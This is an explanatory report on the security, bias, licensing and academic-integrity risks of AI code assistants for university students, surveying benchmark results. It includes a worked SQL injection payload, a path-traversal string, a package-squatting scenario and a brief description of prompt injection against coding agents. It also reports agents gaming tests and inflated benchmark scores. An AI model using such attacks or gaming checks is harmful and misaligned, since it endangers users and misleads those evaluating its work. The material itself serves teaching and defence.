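# Ethics, Bias and Security Concerns in AI Code Generation Tools Used by University Students

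## What code assistants are and what worries educators

A code assistant is a tool that uses a large language model to write, complete, explain or repair computer code on request. Some assistants work inside a code editor and suggest the next few lines as the programmer types. Others are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that can also write programs. University students took up both kinds quickly, and since 2022 their teachers have worried about five things: code that an attacker can exploit, programs that treat some groups of people worse than others, copied code that comes with licence terms, students who rely on the tool and do not learn, and students who hand in work that is not theirs.

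### From a request to a program

Developers train a large language model to predict text by having it guess each next fragment of an enormous amount of writing and adjusting its internal numbers when the guess is poor. OpenAI made Codex, the model behind the early assistant GitHub Copilot, by further training its text model GPT-3 on code from more than 50 million repositories (project folders) on GitHub, where programmers publish and share their work. *Programming Is Hard* (Becker, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues, 2022) puts the total at 159 GB. The OpenAI filters it lists removed files that looked machine-generated, files with very long lines and files with few letters or digits, but did not check whether the code was safe.

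The model answers a request by repeating the same kind of guess. It uses the student's request and any code already in the file to assign a probability to every fragment that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It doesn't look up a correct answer, and because each pick involves some chance, the same request can produce different programs. In *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, Denny, Prather and colleagues (2023) gave Codex seven wordings of a classic beginners' exercise, averaging a list of rainfall readings, and ran each wording 50 times. The 350 programs varied considerably and scored about 50% on average. Many failed when the list held no valid readings, a case that people also forget when they are in a hurry.

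A model trained only to predict code writes typical code, so developers train it further on feedback. People compare answers, and the training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers can also run the model's programs against tests and reward it when they pass. A model trained this way gets good at whatever is measured. If the tests check only whether a program works, a program that works but leaks passwords still receives the full reward.

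The products have changed as much as the models. Copilot began as autocomplete, proposing lines of code that the programmer pressed a key to accept. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, added conversation, so a student could paste in an assignment, get a program with an explanation, and report any problems. A coding agent can also run commands, edit files and install software by itself, then read the resulting errors and try again. (OpenAI now uses the name Codex for its agent; the older model of that name is no longer available.) OpenAI's *Moving Higher Education into the Agentic Era* (2026) describes the shift to agents to professors as a move from "quick Q&A" to delegating "substantial, complex work". Autocomplete shows students each suggestion, but an agent can finish the whole assignment without them reading any of the code.

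### What students can get free

Students can now use all three forms for free. GitHub gives verified students unlimited code completions and limited chat and agent use, though its plan table excludes agents from other firms. In June, GitHub also stopped letting students on this plan choose a model, and software now picks one for each task (*Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans*, 2026). This makes published test results for specific models harder to apply to these students' code.

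OpenAI offers verified university students in the United States and Canada $100 in credits for its Codex agent, usable with a free ChatGPT account. *OpenAI pledges $71 million for Georgia college students to use AI platform* (Armesto, 2026) reports that the company has made the same offer to every college student in the state of Georgia, where it plans a $20 billion data centre.

Universities also buy access. The University of California is getting ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, for all students and faculty, according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). The Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) reports that the one-year deal costs $1.2 million and starts on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's *Deploying Codex in Higher Education* (2026) explains that users can sign in to the Codex agent with a ChatGPT Edu account, so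 the deal could give every student there access to a coding agent, depending on how each campus sets it up. The university's Academic Senate complained that it learned of the decision an hour before the announcement.

Other universities offer different assistants. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Students Put Expanded Claude Access to Use in Classes, Personal Projects* (2026) reports that Harvard College students got Claude, Anthropic's assistant, over the summer, while ChatGPT Edu became available only on request. The University of Oxford's *ChatGPT Edu Rate Card* lists the Codex agent as included for staff and students, within standard limits. Penn State (2026) planned to open a portal with Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models to all students from the autumn.

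Individual teachers at the University of California still decide whether their courses use AI, so a student may have a free coding agent from the university but take a course whose syllabus forbids it.

### The concerns of 2022 and 2023

Becker and colleagues had autocomplete tools in mind and do not mention ChatGPT. They base their position paper on earlier research on beginners and on the tool makers' own warnings, and report no experiment. A year later, in *The Robots are Here*, Prather, Becker and colleagues (2023) reviewed 71 papers on language models in computing education, nearly 80% of them from the first eight months of 2023.

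Misconduct was the most obvious problem, because the tools could already pass first-year programming exams. Denny and colleagues gave Codex the questions from two Python exams that 71 first-year students had taken, and its scores of about 78% would have placed it 17th. Becker and colleagues compared using the tools this way to contract cheating, in which a student pays someone else to do an assignment. A hired programmer may resell the same solution or, as Denny and colleagues add, blackmail the student. An assistant costs almost nothing, varies its solutions and leaves no correspondence with another person. Plagiarism checkers that look for similarity between submissions often miss code written this way.

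It was less clear what should count as cheating. Code editors completed words and lines long before they used language models, and a beginner may not be able to tell one of these completions from a Copilot suggestion. Becker and colleagues thought it unjust to punish a student who cannot tell the difference.

Licensing raised a related problem. An open-source licence sets the terms under which others may reuse public code, and often requires them to credit the author or publish under the same terms. If an assistant reproduces such code without its licence notice, the student may unknowingly owe the author credit. Becker and colleagues accepted that the problem extends well beyond universities, but held that teachers have a duty to explain it. In 2023, Denny and colleagues cited a class action against Copilot on behalf of open-source authors.

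The educators used "bias" to describe two different problems. The first was a mismatch of style. The training code comes largely from experienced programmers, so beginners may receive constructions that their course has not taught. The second was social bias, meaning program logic that treats people differently by traits such as gender, race or age when the task gives no reason to. For example, a student might ask for a function that ranks scholarship applicants and get one that deducts points for age, even though the request never mentioned age. Becker and colleagues' evidence for social bias was a warning from Codex's developers that its code could reflect stereotypes.

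A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something its author did not intend. For example, a login form might paste whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may then be able to read every account. This flaw is called SQL injection, and it is listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of flaw. Researchers often search for such flaws with static analysis, which automatically inspects code for known flaw patterns without running it. A static analyser would flag the login form because the visitor's text reaches the database command with no safeguard in between. The method is practical for checking thousands of programs, but it misses some flaws and raises false alarms, so percentages of insecure code based on it are approximate.

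Becker and colleagues gave security a single paragraph. Earlier tests had shown that assistants can write insecure code, though how often depends heavily on the test. Codex's developers had said that people must oversee its output. Amazon's rival tool, CodeWhisperer, came with a vulnerability scanner that had not yet been tested.

Another worry is overreliance, which means accepting an assistant's output without the checking or understanding the task requires. Becker and colleagues feared that students accustomed to instant suggestions would stop reading the problem statement and so never think through the steps of a solution. Prather and colleagues found that overreliance was the most common worry about student learning in the papers they reviewed, while academic integrity was the most common worry about teaching. They also describe an "illusion of capability", in which students believe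 they are making progress and misjudge how much they have mastered.

Some of these worries are now dated. Becker and colleagues expected students to face a lot of broken code, noting that 11% of the Python solutions from DeepMind's AlphaCode contained syntax errors and 35% of its C++ solutions did not compile. Coding agents now compile their own code and fix what fails. The harder problem is code that runs but has faults that running it does not reveal, such as vulnerabilities, biased logic and missing licence notices.

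The evidence behind the early list was also thin. Of the 71 papers, 35 tested what the models could do, 17 were position papers, surveys or interviews, and only nine studied people programming with the tools. The first security experiments that these educators cited had conflicting results. The 2022 and 2023 papers are best read as sensible predictions.

### Why students are a special case

Professional programmers face most of these problems too, and the standard advice to them is to check what the assistant writes. Denny and colleagues point out that novices lack the knowledge to follow this advice. Somebody who has never heard of SQL injection will not notice that the login form described above is vulnerable to it.

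Courses also reward code that works. An introductory course typically sets dozens of small exercises, and an automatic grader runs each submission against test cases. Unless a teacher has added a security check, a student who submits vulnerable code from an assistant loses no marks for it. The tests also do not measure whether the student understands the code. Denny and colleagues observe that teachers of first courses have long assumed that students will learn about testing and security later, but many of those students are not majoring in computing and may never take a later course.

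Students' habits are also still forming. Learning to program includes learning to notice when one is stuck and work out why, a skill psychologists call metacognition. Denny and colleagues thought heavy use of assistants might hinder it, and Prather and colleagues added that students may pick up poor style from poor examples. In 2023, both concerns were only reasonable guesses.

### The case for student use

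The same educators also saw many benefits. A beginner who gets stuck late at night has no teacher to ask, and programming error messages have baffled novices for decades. An assistant will explain the message immediately and rephrase the explanation. Early explanations were uneven. When Denny and colleagues had Codex explain programs, 90% of its explanations covered all of the code, but only about 70% of the explanations of individual lines were correct. They found ChatGPT considerably better within a year. Assistants can also supply model solutions that teachers have no time to write, and some starter code for students who don't know how to begin.

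The other main argument concerns employment. Becker and colleagues confidently predicted that professional software would contain more and more generated code, and concluded that courses should shift towards reading and evaluating code. Prather and colleagues describe interviews with 20 instructors in nine countries whose immediate concern was cheating. The instructors were divided over the longer term. Some wanted to resist the tools and teach conventionally, while others wanted to build them into courses because employers would expect students to use them. Even those who want to include assistants have to decide when, because introducing them too early encourages overreliance and waiting too long leaves students unprepared.

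A University of California spokesperson told the Daily Bruin that access to AI tools is uneven and that a university-wide deal helps students who cannot afford them. But Prather and colleagues cite early findings that students who already knew more gained more from code generators, so equal access could still widen the gap between strong and weak students.

Becker and colleagues also cite the calculator as a precedent. A review of 79 studies recommended calculators for all school mathematics classes from kindergarten on, but Becker and colleagues leave open whether code generation will gain similar acceptance. The comparison is somewhat generous to code assistants because, unlike calculators, they can give different answers to the same question.

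### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have since studied these concerns in several ways, and people often use one kind of result to answer a different kind of question. For instance, if a model writes insecure code in a laboratory test, that does not mean a student would have submitted the code.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the tool alone | How often does this model write insecure or biased code on these tasks? | No student reads, repairs or rejects the code |
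| Legal documents | What may a person reuse, and on what terms? | Little information on how often copying happens |
| Controlled experiments | Does an assistant change the code people write, or what they remember? | Short tasks, often small groups, and models that soon go out of date |
| Classroom trials | Does teaching students to check generated code help? | Often a single course with its own teacher |
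| Records of real courses and competitions | What do students do when marks or prizes are at stake? | Much else changes at the same time, so causes are hard to separate |
| Surveys | What do students report doing and believing? | Faulty memory, and good reasons not to admit misconduct |

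## Security tests of the code that assistants write

The login form described earlier makes a good first example, because its flaw and its repair each take only a line or two. Suppose a student asks an assistant for a Python function that checks a name and password against a small SQLite database. The assistant might write this:

```python
query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}' AND password = '{password}'"
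cursor.execute(query)
```

The first line pastes whatever the visitor typed into a database command, and the second line runs it. For ordinary visitors the function works. The right password finds the user and a wrong one finds nobody. But an attacker can type `alice' --` as the name and leave the password blank, and then the database receives this command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password = ''
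```

The apostrophe after "alice" ends the name early, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, which the database skips. The password check is in the skipped part, so the attacker gets into Alice's account. The corrected line looks like this:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?", (name, password))
```

The question marks are placeholders. The database now receives the command and the visitor's text separately, so it searches for a user whose name really is `alice' --` and finds nobody. (The function still compares plain-text passwords, which is a different flaw. A real site should store only a scrambled version, called a hash.)

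### Why models write flawed code

Assistants write insecure code partly because their training code includes many programs that paste text into database commands. The surrounding code also affects what they suggest. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, had GitHub Copilot complete a function that removes an email address from a subscription database, and 6 of its 25 suggestions were open to SQL injection. After they added a safe database function to the same file, none of 18 suggestions had the flaw. When the added function was flawed, 17 of 18 suggestions had it too. A student who asks for help with a badly written project may well get more code of the same kind.

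Newer models can also reproduce specific flawed programs from memory. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents on tasks built from real vulnerabilities, and security experts reviewed 120 of the failed attempts. The two best performers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its flaw.

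Another reason is that students usually describe what a program should do and don't mention who might attack it. Good programming habits make up for some of this omission. On tasks prone to memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, about 34% of the agents' attempts both worked and avoided the error. But when safety depended on an unstated rule about which data a reply may reveal, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded.

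Training that rewards working code probably adds to the problem. In one attempt that Wu and colleagues describe, the agent Kimi-K3 rebuilt a file-import feature and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could be because developers focus on training agents to pass tests. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report results consistent with this explanation. In one agent setup, replacing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro doubled the share of tasks with working code, but among tasks that both models could solve, the share with secure code rose only by a factor of 1.3. Neither team tested whether training a model with different rewards made its code safer, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

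### How the tests work

Researchers usually pick a type of flaw from the CWE catalogue, such as SQL injection, and write a task whose most obvious solution would contain it. They give the task to a model, often many times because the answers vary, and check each answer for the flaw.

Static analysis is the easier way to look for security flaws. Testers can also run the finished program and attack it with input such as `alice' --`. A successful attack proves that the flaw is real, but this method finds only the flaws for which somebody has written an attack. The tests can also be faulty. When Wu and colleagues' experts examined an existing collection of security tests, they found that many checked the program's text and that a program could sometimes pass by including the right comments. They rewrote the tests for every task they took from the collection.

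Pearce and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in August 2021, when Copilot was still in preview. They wrote 89 scenarios, requested up to 25 Copilot suggestions for each and got 1,689 programs. GitHub's static analyser CodeQL checked most of the ordinary software, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable.

The 40% figure describes scenarios that the researchers designed to elicit insecure code, though people have often repeated it as if it described all code from assistants. But the researchers looked for only one type of flaw in each program and counted only definite cases, so they will have missed some flaws. They also did not check whether the programs did what the scenario asked. The figure is obsolete as a measure of today's tools, though later researchers have kept reusing the scenarios.

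### Seven assistants, 81 requests

In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, a study from Carleton University in Canada, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave seven tools the same 81 Python requests, which other researchers had derived from the 2021 scenarios. The tools were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini, Perplexity, Phind-70B, Amazon CodeWhisperer and IBM watsonx. The requests describe features in plain English, such as a page where users upload an image, and do not name the security flaw that the task could lead to. A few specify a safeguard, such as hashing the password.

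The 567 programs contained 995 vulnerabilities. CodeWhisperer did best, with at least one flaw in 73% of its programs, while the other six tools had flaws in 85% to 90% of theirs. Six types made up more than nine-tenths of the total:

| Flaw | Number found | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed information (CWE-200) | 381 | A web app starts in debug mode |
| Poorly protected passwords (CWE-522) | 210 | The database holds plain-text passwords |
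| Unrestricted file upload (CWE-434) | 130 | The code checks a file's extension but not its contents |
| Passwords or keys in the code (CWE-798) | 82 | A web app's secret key sits in the source file |
| Access outside the intended folder (CWE-22) | 66 | A visitor requests `../../etc/passwd` and gets it |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 51 | The visitor's text goes straight into a database command |

Morkonda and colleagues rate 98% of the flaws as high or critical in severity. Each rating reflects how serious that type of flaw has been in real software, not how serious it is in the particular program.

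Debug mode accounts for about a quarter of the security problems the researchers found. In Flask, a popular Python toolkit for web applications, this setting opens an interactive console when something goes wrong. It is a normal way to find mistakes on a student's own laptop, but on a public server the console can let a stranger run commands. Some of the generated programs carried a comment advising the user to switch debug mode off before publishing. The researchers reasonably reply that people forget, and that assistants should leave it off by default.

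The ranking of the tools also depends on how serious one considers this setting. By total flaws, CodeWhisperer (98) and watsonx (120) look clearly safer than the others, which range from 148 for Perplexity and Phind to 173 for Claude. Without the exposed-information category, CodeWhisperer still has the fewest flaws (63), but watsonx has the most (103). The programs watsonx wrote were also the shortest. Asked for a function that checks whether a web address responds, it wrote seven lines that were open to attack. When the researchers asked it to "validate and sanitize the input", it wrote a much safer version of 36 lines.

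Some of the counts are unreliable. CodeQL found no examples of six of the twelve flaw types, so the researchers had GPT-4o look for those, even though it was one of the seven tools being tested. GPT-4o reported 20 cases of unsafe deserialisation, which means turning stored data back into program objects in a way that lets an attacker insert commands. But the researchers' own review found no program that used the unsafe functions for this, so at least some of the 20 were probably false alarms.

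In one sign of progress, none of the programs used MD5, an obsolete way of hashing passwords that Copilot had often suggested in 2021. But the models date from around 2024, and the study tested single answers to single requests, so it provides little evidence about agents that can run and revise their own work.

### Coding agents in 2026

The newer benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) give agents larger tasks and count a solution only if it works and resists attack. If they tested only for security, an empty program would get a perfect score.

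Zhao and colleagues built one of these, SusVibes, from 186 features of real Python projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and ran hidden tests on the result. Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for up to 57% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8% of them. The highest secure score among the twelve combinations of model and agent software was 12.9%.

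Another failure was in a password check in the web toolkit Django. The agent's code correctly refused a login when an account had no usable password, but it replied too quickly because it skipped the slow calculation used in a normal check. An attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist. Few students would spot this flaw by reading the code, and the code would appear to work correctly when they ran it.

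Scores on SusVibes have since risen quickly. Endor Labs, a software-security company, runs new agents on the same tasks. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists 24% as the best security score in April 2026, achieved by GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor. By September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote working code for 87.2% of the tasks and secure working code for 37.4%, up from 19.6% for the previous version, Fable 5.0.

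The size of this improvement is uncertain because Endor Labs has had to correct its scoring. The fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Compagna therefore does not count solutions that an agent recalled or looked up, and leaves out tasks whose tests are unreasonably strict. Claude Opus 5 would have scored 46.4% and beaten Fable 5.1 if recalled fixes had counted, but it scored 32.4% without them. An earlier Endor Labs article, *Recall not reasoning*, reported that cheating and scoring errors had inflated some results.

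Wu and colleagues published the newest of these benchmarks, LSCBench, in October 2026. It covers seven programming languages and has 450 tasks, three for each of 150 real vulnerabilities. The agent has to fill in a missing function, rewrite whole files or rebuild a large part of the project, and the instructions never mention security. The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best at producing secure working code, Claude Fable 5, did so for only 25.1%. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six agents produced secure working code.

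Members of Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote the paper, and the team's own model helped build the tasks and was then tested on them. It ranked in the middle of the models tested, so there is no obvious sign of an advantage.

Results were better on a third benchmark, *BaxBench* (2025), which has 392 tasks based on 28 scenarios. Each task is to write the server side of a web application. Testers check that the application works and then attack it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a run of the 28 scenarios with one web toolkit and no reminder about security. Of the 28 programs, 26 worked, and 17 of those survived the attacks. The count of 17 may be slightly too high because some security tests did not finish for five programs.

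| Benchmark and date | Tool | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 84.9% | 24% |
| SusVibes, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| LSCBench, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% |
| BaxBench, October 2026 | One model without agent tools | 93% | 61% |

Much of the gap between 25% and 61% comes from the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult vulnerabilities, most of them from large existing projects, whereas each BaxBench task is to write a new web application. That is closer to what a student would build, so the BaxBench figure may be the better guide to a term project, though 28 programs are a small sample.

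Few homework exercises resemble either benchmark. These percentages do not apply to a program that averages rainfall readings, for example, because it has no passwords, visitors or attackers. They are relevant to courses on databases, web development and security, and to projects that students put online.

### Asking the assistant to fix it

Götz and Schaad (2024), in *You still have to study*, tested how much the security of the code improves when the request is better. They used ChatGPT, Copilot, CodeWhisperer and Meta's CodeLlama to build a small application for storing personal notes, in both Python and JavaScript. A programmer with a degree in information security then checked each version for 17 types of flaw. The first versions contained between 29% and 65% of these types, depending on the assistant and the language.

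The researchers then asked for repairs in stages. They first told the assistant to make the code secure. If that failed, they added hints, and if the hints failed, they explained the solution step by step. The general request fixed most of ChatGPT's flaws, raising its Python version from 71% to 94% secure. CodeWhisperer's Python version rose only from 35% to 41% after the same request, and reached 94% after more detailed help. By the end, every version was between 94% and 100% secure.

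Both assistants changed the insecure code only when the hint named the fix or the attack, so the person had to know one or the other. CodeWhisperer's JavaScript code for registering new users pasted their text into a database command, as in the example above. Asking it to "interact securely with the database" changed nothing, but adding "by using parametered variables", which means placeholders, fixed the flaw. Copilot's code let users write files outside the intended folder. Copilot did not respond to "make it more secure" or to a hint about sanitising input, and changed the relevant line only when the request named path traversal, the technical term for the attack.

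Even that repair looks doubtful. The corrected line printed in the paper only normalises the file path. In JavaScript's standard library, this simplifies the `..` steps but does not keep the path inside the folder. Unless the rest of the code checks for this, the expert accepted a flawed answer.

These models are much older than the ones students now use, and newer agents respond better to a general reminder about security. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every LSCBench task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's secure score rose from about 25% to 46%, and two other models gained 16 to 17 points, with almost no loss of working code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. Students have little reason not to add such a sentence, since it requires no security training.

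More than half of the tasks still failed, and naming the flaw in advance does not always help. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet the exact CWE type to avoid, its secure score on SusVibes rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Götz and Schaad's near-perfect results came from a very different set-up. Their expert looked at the finished code of a small application, pointed to a specific weakness and kept going until the answer was acceptable. Zhao and colleagues gave one warning before the agent started work in a large project.

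A novice can copy the warning but cannot inspect the code as the expert did. A student who does not know about placeholders cannot ask for them or tell whether the second answer is safer than the first. An assistant's ability to repair its code on request therefore helps that student much less than one would expect from the final percentages.

### Packages and files from strangers

Some risks come from packages, the ready-made software that most programs rely on and that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Götz and Schaad found that all four assistants recommended csurf, a JavaScript package meant to stop one website from sending unwanted requests to another in a user's name. Its developers had abandoned it in 2022 because of security flaws, and its npm page carried a warning.

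A model can also recommend a package that does not exist, because it predicts plausible names the same way it predicts any other text. At first this causes only an error message. But the same invented name may appear in answers to many people, and package registries let almost anyone claim an unused name. An attacker who notices the repeated name can register it and upload harmful code. The next student who copies the installation command then downloads that code and may run it immediately.

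Before students install an unfamiliar package, it helps to check who maintains it, how old it is and whether established projects use it. A package's existence is little evidence that it is safe, because an attacker may have published it. Coding agents make these checks harder because they can install packages themselves, and a student may never see the names.

Agents also read a lot of text that their user did not write, including downloaded starter code, documentation and web pages. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in that text, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the student. As in SQL injection, instructions and outside text arrive mixed together. Placeholders reliably keep the two apart in SQL, but language models have no equivalent. The possible damage depends on what the agent can access. An agent that works in a separate folder, has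 no access to passwords and asks before running commands can do much less harm than one with full control of a laptop.

### The missing human comparison

The percentages in this section don't show whether students would write safer code without an assistant. Beginners also write code with SQL injection flaws, and the models learned the pattern from human code. Morkonda and colleagues say they cannot tell whether assistants have made software more or less secure. They cite a 2023 comparison by Asare and colleagues, in which language models did about as well as human developers.

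SusVibes allows only a lopsided comparison between agents and human programmers. Every task comes from a feature that a person first wrote insecurely, so the original programmers would all score zero, while Fable 5.1 avoided the flaw in more than a third of the tasks. The benchmark leaves out all the features that people wrote securely the first time, and an agent might introduce flaws into some of those, so the result does not show that Fable 5.1 is safer than a programmer.

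To measure the effect of the tool, researchers have to give the same task to people with and without it.

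## Tests for bias in generated code

Researchers test assistants for bias much as they test for vulnerabilities, by setting many tasks and counting the programs that fail. People use the word "bias" for three problems. The first is social bias, as in the scholarship function that deducts points for age. The second is unequal help, where a student who writes requests in Chinese, for example, gets worse answers than one who writes in English. The third is a tendency to choose certain programming languages, libraries and styles. Most of the research concerns social bias.

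### How to test a function for social bias

Suppose a student asks for a function that decides who can get a loan, and the assistant writes this:

```python
def can_get_loan(income, debt, gender):
    score = 0
    if income > 40000:
        score += 2
    if debt < 10000:
        score += 1
    if gender == "male":
        score += 1
    return score >= 3
```

The test runs the function on two people who differ only in gender. With an income of 50,000 and a debt of 15,000, a man scores 3 and gets the loan, while a woman scores 2 and doesn't, so the function is biased by gender. If both had a debt of 5,000, he would score 4 and she would score 3, so both would get the loan and the test would miss the bias. Researchers therefore try many combinations of income and debt, and count the function as biased if any pair gets different answers.

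They then calculate a bias score for the assistant:

bias score = biased functions ÷ all functions tested

In an invented example, an assistant writes 20 loan functions. Five treat men and women differently, four treat younger and older people differently, and two of these do both. The bias score is 5/20, or 25%, for gender and 4/20, or 20%, for age. Seven functions have at least one of the two biases, so the overall score is 35%.

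Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, automated this test. Their software reads the generated functions, collects the values that appear in them (such as ages 30 and 50) and runs them with every combination. For one model, it found 141 of the 153 cases of bias that the researchers identified by reading the code, and it raised no false alarms. It missed some functions that treated people over 65 differently because it had not tried any age that high. With more values, it caught all 153, but testing took over an hour instead of about a minute.

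The software detects different treatment but cannot determine whether it is justified. Huang and colleagues include education among their protected attributes, the traits that should not affect the decision. A hiring function that requires a degree therefore counts as biased, though many people would call this an ordinary job requirement. The separate scores for gender and race are easier to interpret than the overall score.

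### What the benchmarks found

The first tests used loaded requests. In *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed each model two harmless functions, one that finds bad cars and one that finds delicious apples. They then gave it the first line of a function called `find_disgusting_people`, with ethnicity as an input, and had it write the rest. A classifier the researchers trained marked 82.6% of Codex's answers as biased.

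We can learn little about coursework from this figure, because students don't ask for such functions and there is hardly any fair way to complete one. It also partly measures how reliably a model continues a pattern. Codex scored about the same (82.4%) when the adjective was flattering, such as "superb". The smallest model tested, which was much worse at programming, scored only 9.4%.

Huang and colleagues tested models with more realistic requests. Each of the 334 tasks concerned income, employment or health insurance and listed attributes that the model could choose to use. The share of functions with gender bias ranged from 13.5% for Google's PaLM 2 to 49.1% for Anthropic's Claude Instant, and was 38.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4-turbo had the highest rate of age bias, 52.1%. Race bias was rare, at 3% or less for every model.

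The results also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran each request five times, GPT-4-turbo wrote an age-biased function at least once for 84% of the requests, but all five times for only 18%. Two students who type the same request may therefore get different results, one fair and one biased. A teacher who tries an assignment once and gets a fair function learns little about what the class will receive.

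*Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi et al., 2024) tested four models on 343 tasks, including 51 about university admissions and awards. Each request contained a neutral instruction and a description of a person, with fields such as gender, religion and college major. The researchers marked any trait, such as age, that was relevant to a task. When asked to select people suited to journalism, GPT-3.5 wrote a function that accepted journalism majors unless they were transgender.

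The overall scores ranged from 28.3% for Meta's CodeLlama to 60.6% for GPT-3.5. Where race affected the result, GPT-3.5 most often selected Black people, Google's model white people and CodeLlama Asian people. Students therefore can't use familiar stereotypes to predict which group a model will favour.

*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also tests university admission decisions, along with hiring and medical ones. The researchers showed each model a fair function that scored candidates on relevant qualities, then asked for a similar one. All 11 models tended to give extra points to university applicants whose parents had advanced degrees. Most also favoured applicants from high-income families, though GPT-4o was more balanced. In hiring, most models favoured younger candidates.

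Some of the differences were attempts to help a disadvantaged group. For jobs held mostly by men, code from the GPT models sometimes gave women extra points, with the explanation that this would promote gender diversity. The benchmark counts this as bias too. Whether an employer may award such points is a legal and political question, but a student who asked only for a scoring function should at least know the code contains this rule.

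Du and colleagues also had the models write test cases, which are sample inputs for checking a program. Programming courses often require them. The models were generally more biased when writing test cases than when writing functions. When asked for an example of a person at high risk of HIV, they frequently made up a Black man. Such an example puts a stereotype into the student's submitted work, even though it doesn't change what the program decides.

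### Do the requests invite the bias?

One objection to these benchmarks is that their prompts include the protected attributes. If a request lists gender among the available inputs, it may be reasonable for the model to write code that uses gender.

Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, varied this part of the request for GPT-4o and Gemini. One version told the model to use every attribute on the list, and another let it pick the essential ones. A third asked the model to suggest what information a credit decision needs before showing it the list. A fourth explained what a protected attribute is and named one. They also used a more lenient test, which counted a function as biased only if changing the attribute altered the decision for more than 10% of the people in a dataset. They still found widespread bias across attributes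 and datasets, even after several attempts to reduce it.

In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) tested the objection that models simply use every attribute they are offered. They added three useless attributes (ID number, favourite colour and favourite prime number) to seven datasets on subjects such as credit, insurance and crime. Llama 3.3 70B used 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of the useless ones.

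Those figures come from machine-learning programs, which learn a rule from past records rather than following rules a programmer wrote. The programmer still chooses which data columns the program learns from. Across ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, the chosen columns included a given sensitive attribute about 88% of the time. When the researchers asked for ordinary if-statements instead, the figure was about 59%. A student may find this kind of bias harder to notice because "sex" appears only in a list of column names, not in a line that gives men an extra point.

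Bui and colleagues call the inclusion of these attributes a deliberate choice, but the models may simply be following the common machine learning practice of keeping any column that improves predictions. Age and sex often help predict income in past records, but the models don't seem to account for the discrimination those records may reflect. Bui and colleagues also counted only whether a program used an attribute, not whether the attribute changed its decisions.

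The objection is still partly right because all of these benchmarks supply the sensitive attributes at some point, so they do not measure how often an assistant would bring up gender or age unprompted. The scores apply to projects whose data already includes such fields, as student databases and hiring datasets often do, but most introductory exercises do not involve people.

### Newer models

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reduces bias by running nine fairly small open models on the FairCoder decision tasks, with and without reasoning. On average, reasoning cut the share of biased functions from 64% to 40%. Medical decisions remained the worst category, at 54%.

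Results for individual models differed widely from the average. With reasoning, the share fell from 56% to 7% for Qwen3-32B but rose from 60% to 64% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The three models with the largest falls in bias also had the largest falls in code quality, measured by a tool that looks for errors and poor style. CodeLlama's quality score, for instance, dropped from 0.47 to 0.14. Some of the apparent reduction in bias may therefore come from broken or incomplete functions that contain fewer rules of any kind.

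Sensible reasoning did not guarantee a fair program either. In one case, a model's written reasoning included a reminder not to disadvantage any group, but the program it then generated gave an extra point to every applicant who was male or belonged to a minority.

| Test | Models | What counted as bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Codex | Singling out a group after a loaded request | 82.6% |
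| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | The answer changes with gender | 38.9% |
| Ling and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | The answer changes with any of seven traits | 60.6% |
| Bui and colleagues, 2026 | Ten models | A machine-learning program uses a given sensitive attribute | about 88% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Nine open models with reasoning | Different groups get different points | 40% |

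These percentages do not form a trend because the tests use different tasks and definitions of bias. None of the tests covers the Claude Fable models that did best in the recent security benchmarks, so the level of social bias in the strongest current assistants is uncertain.

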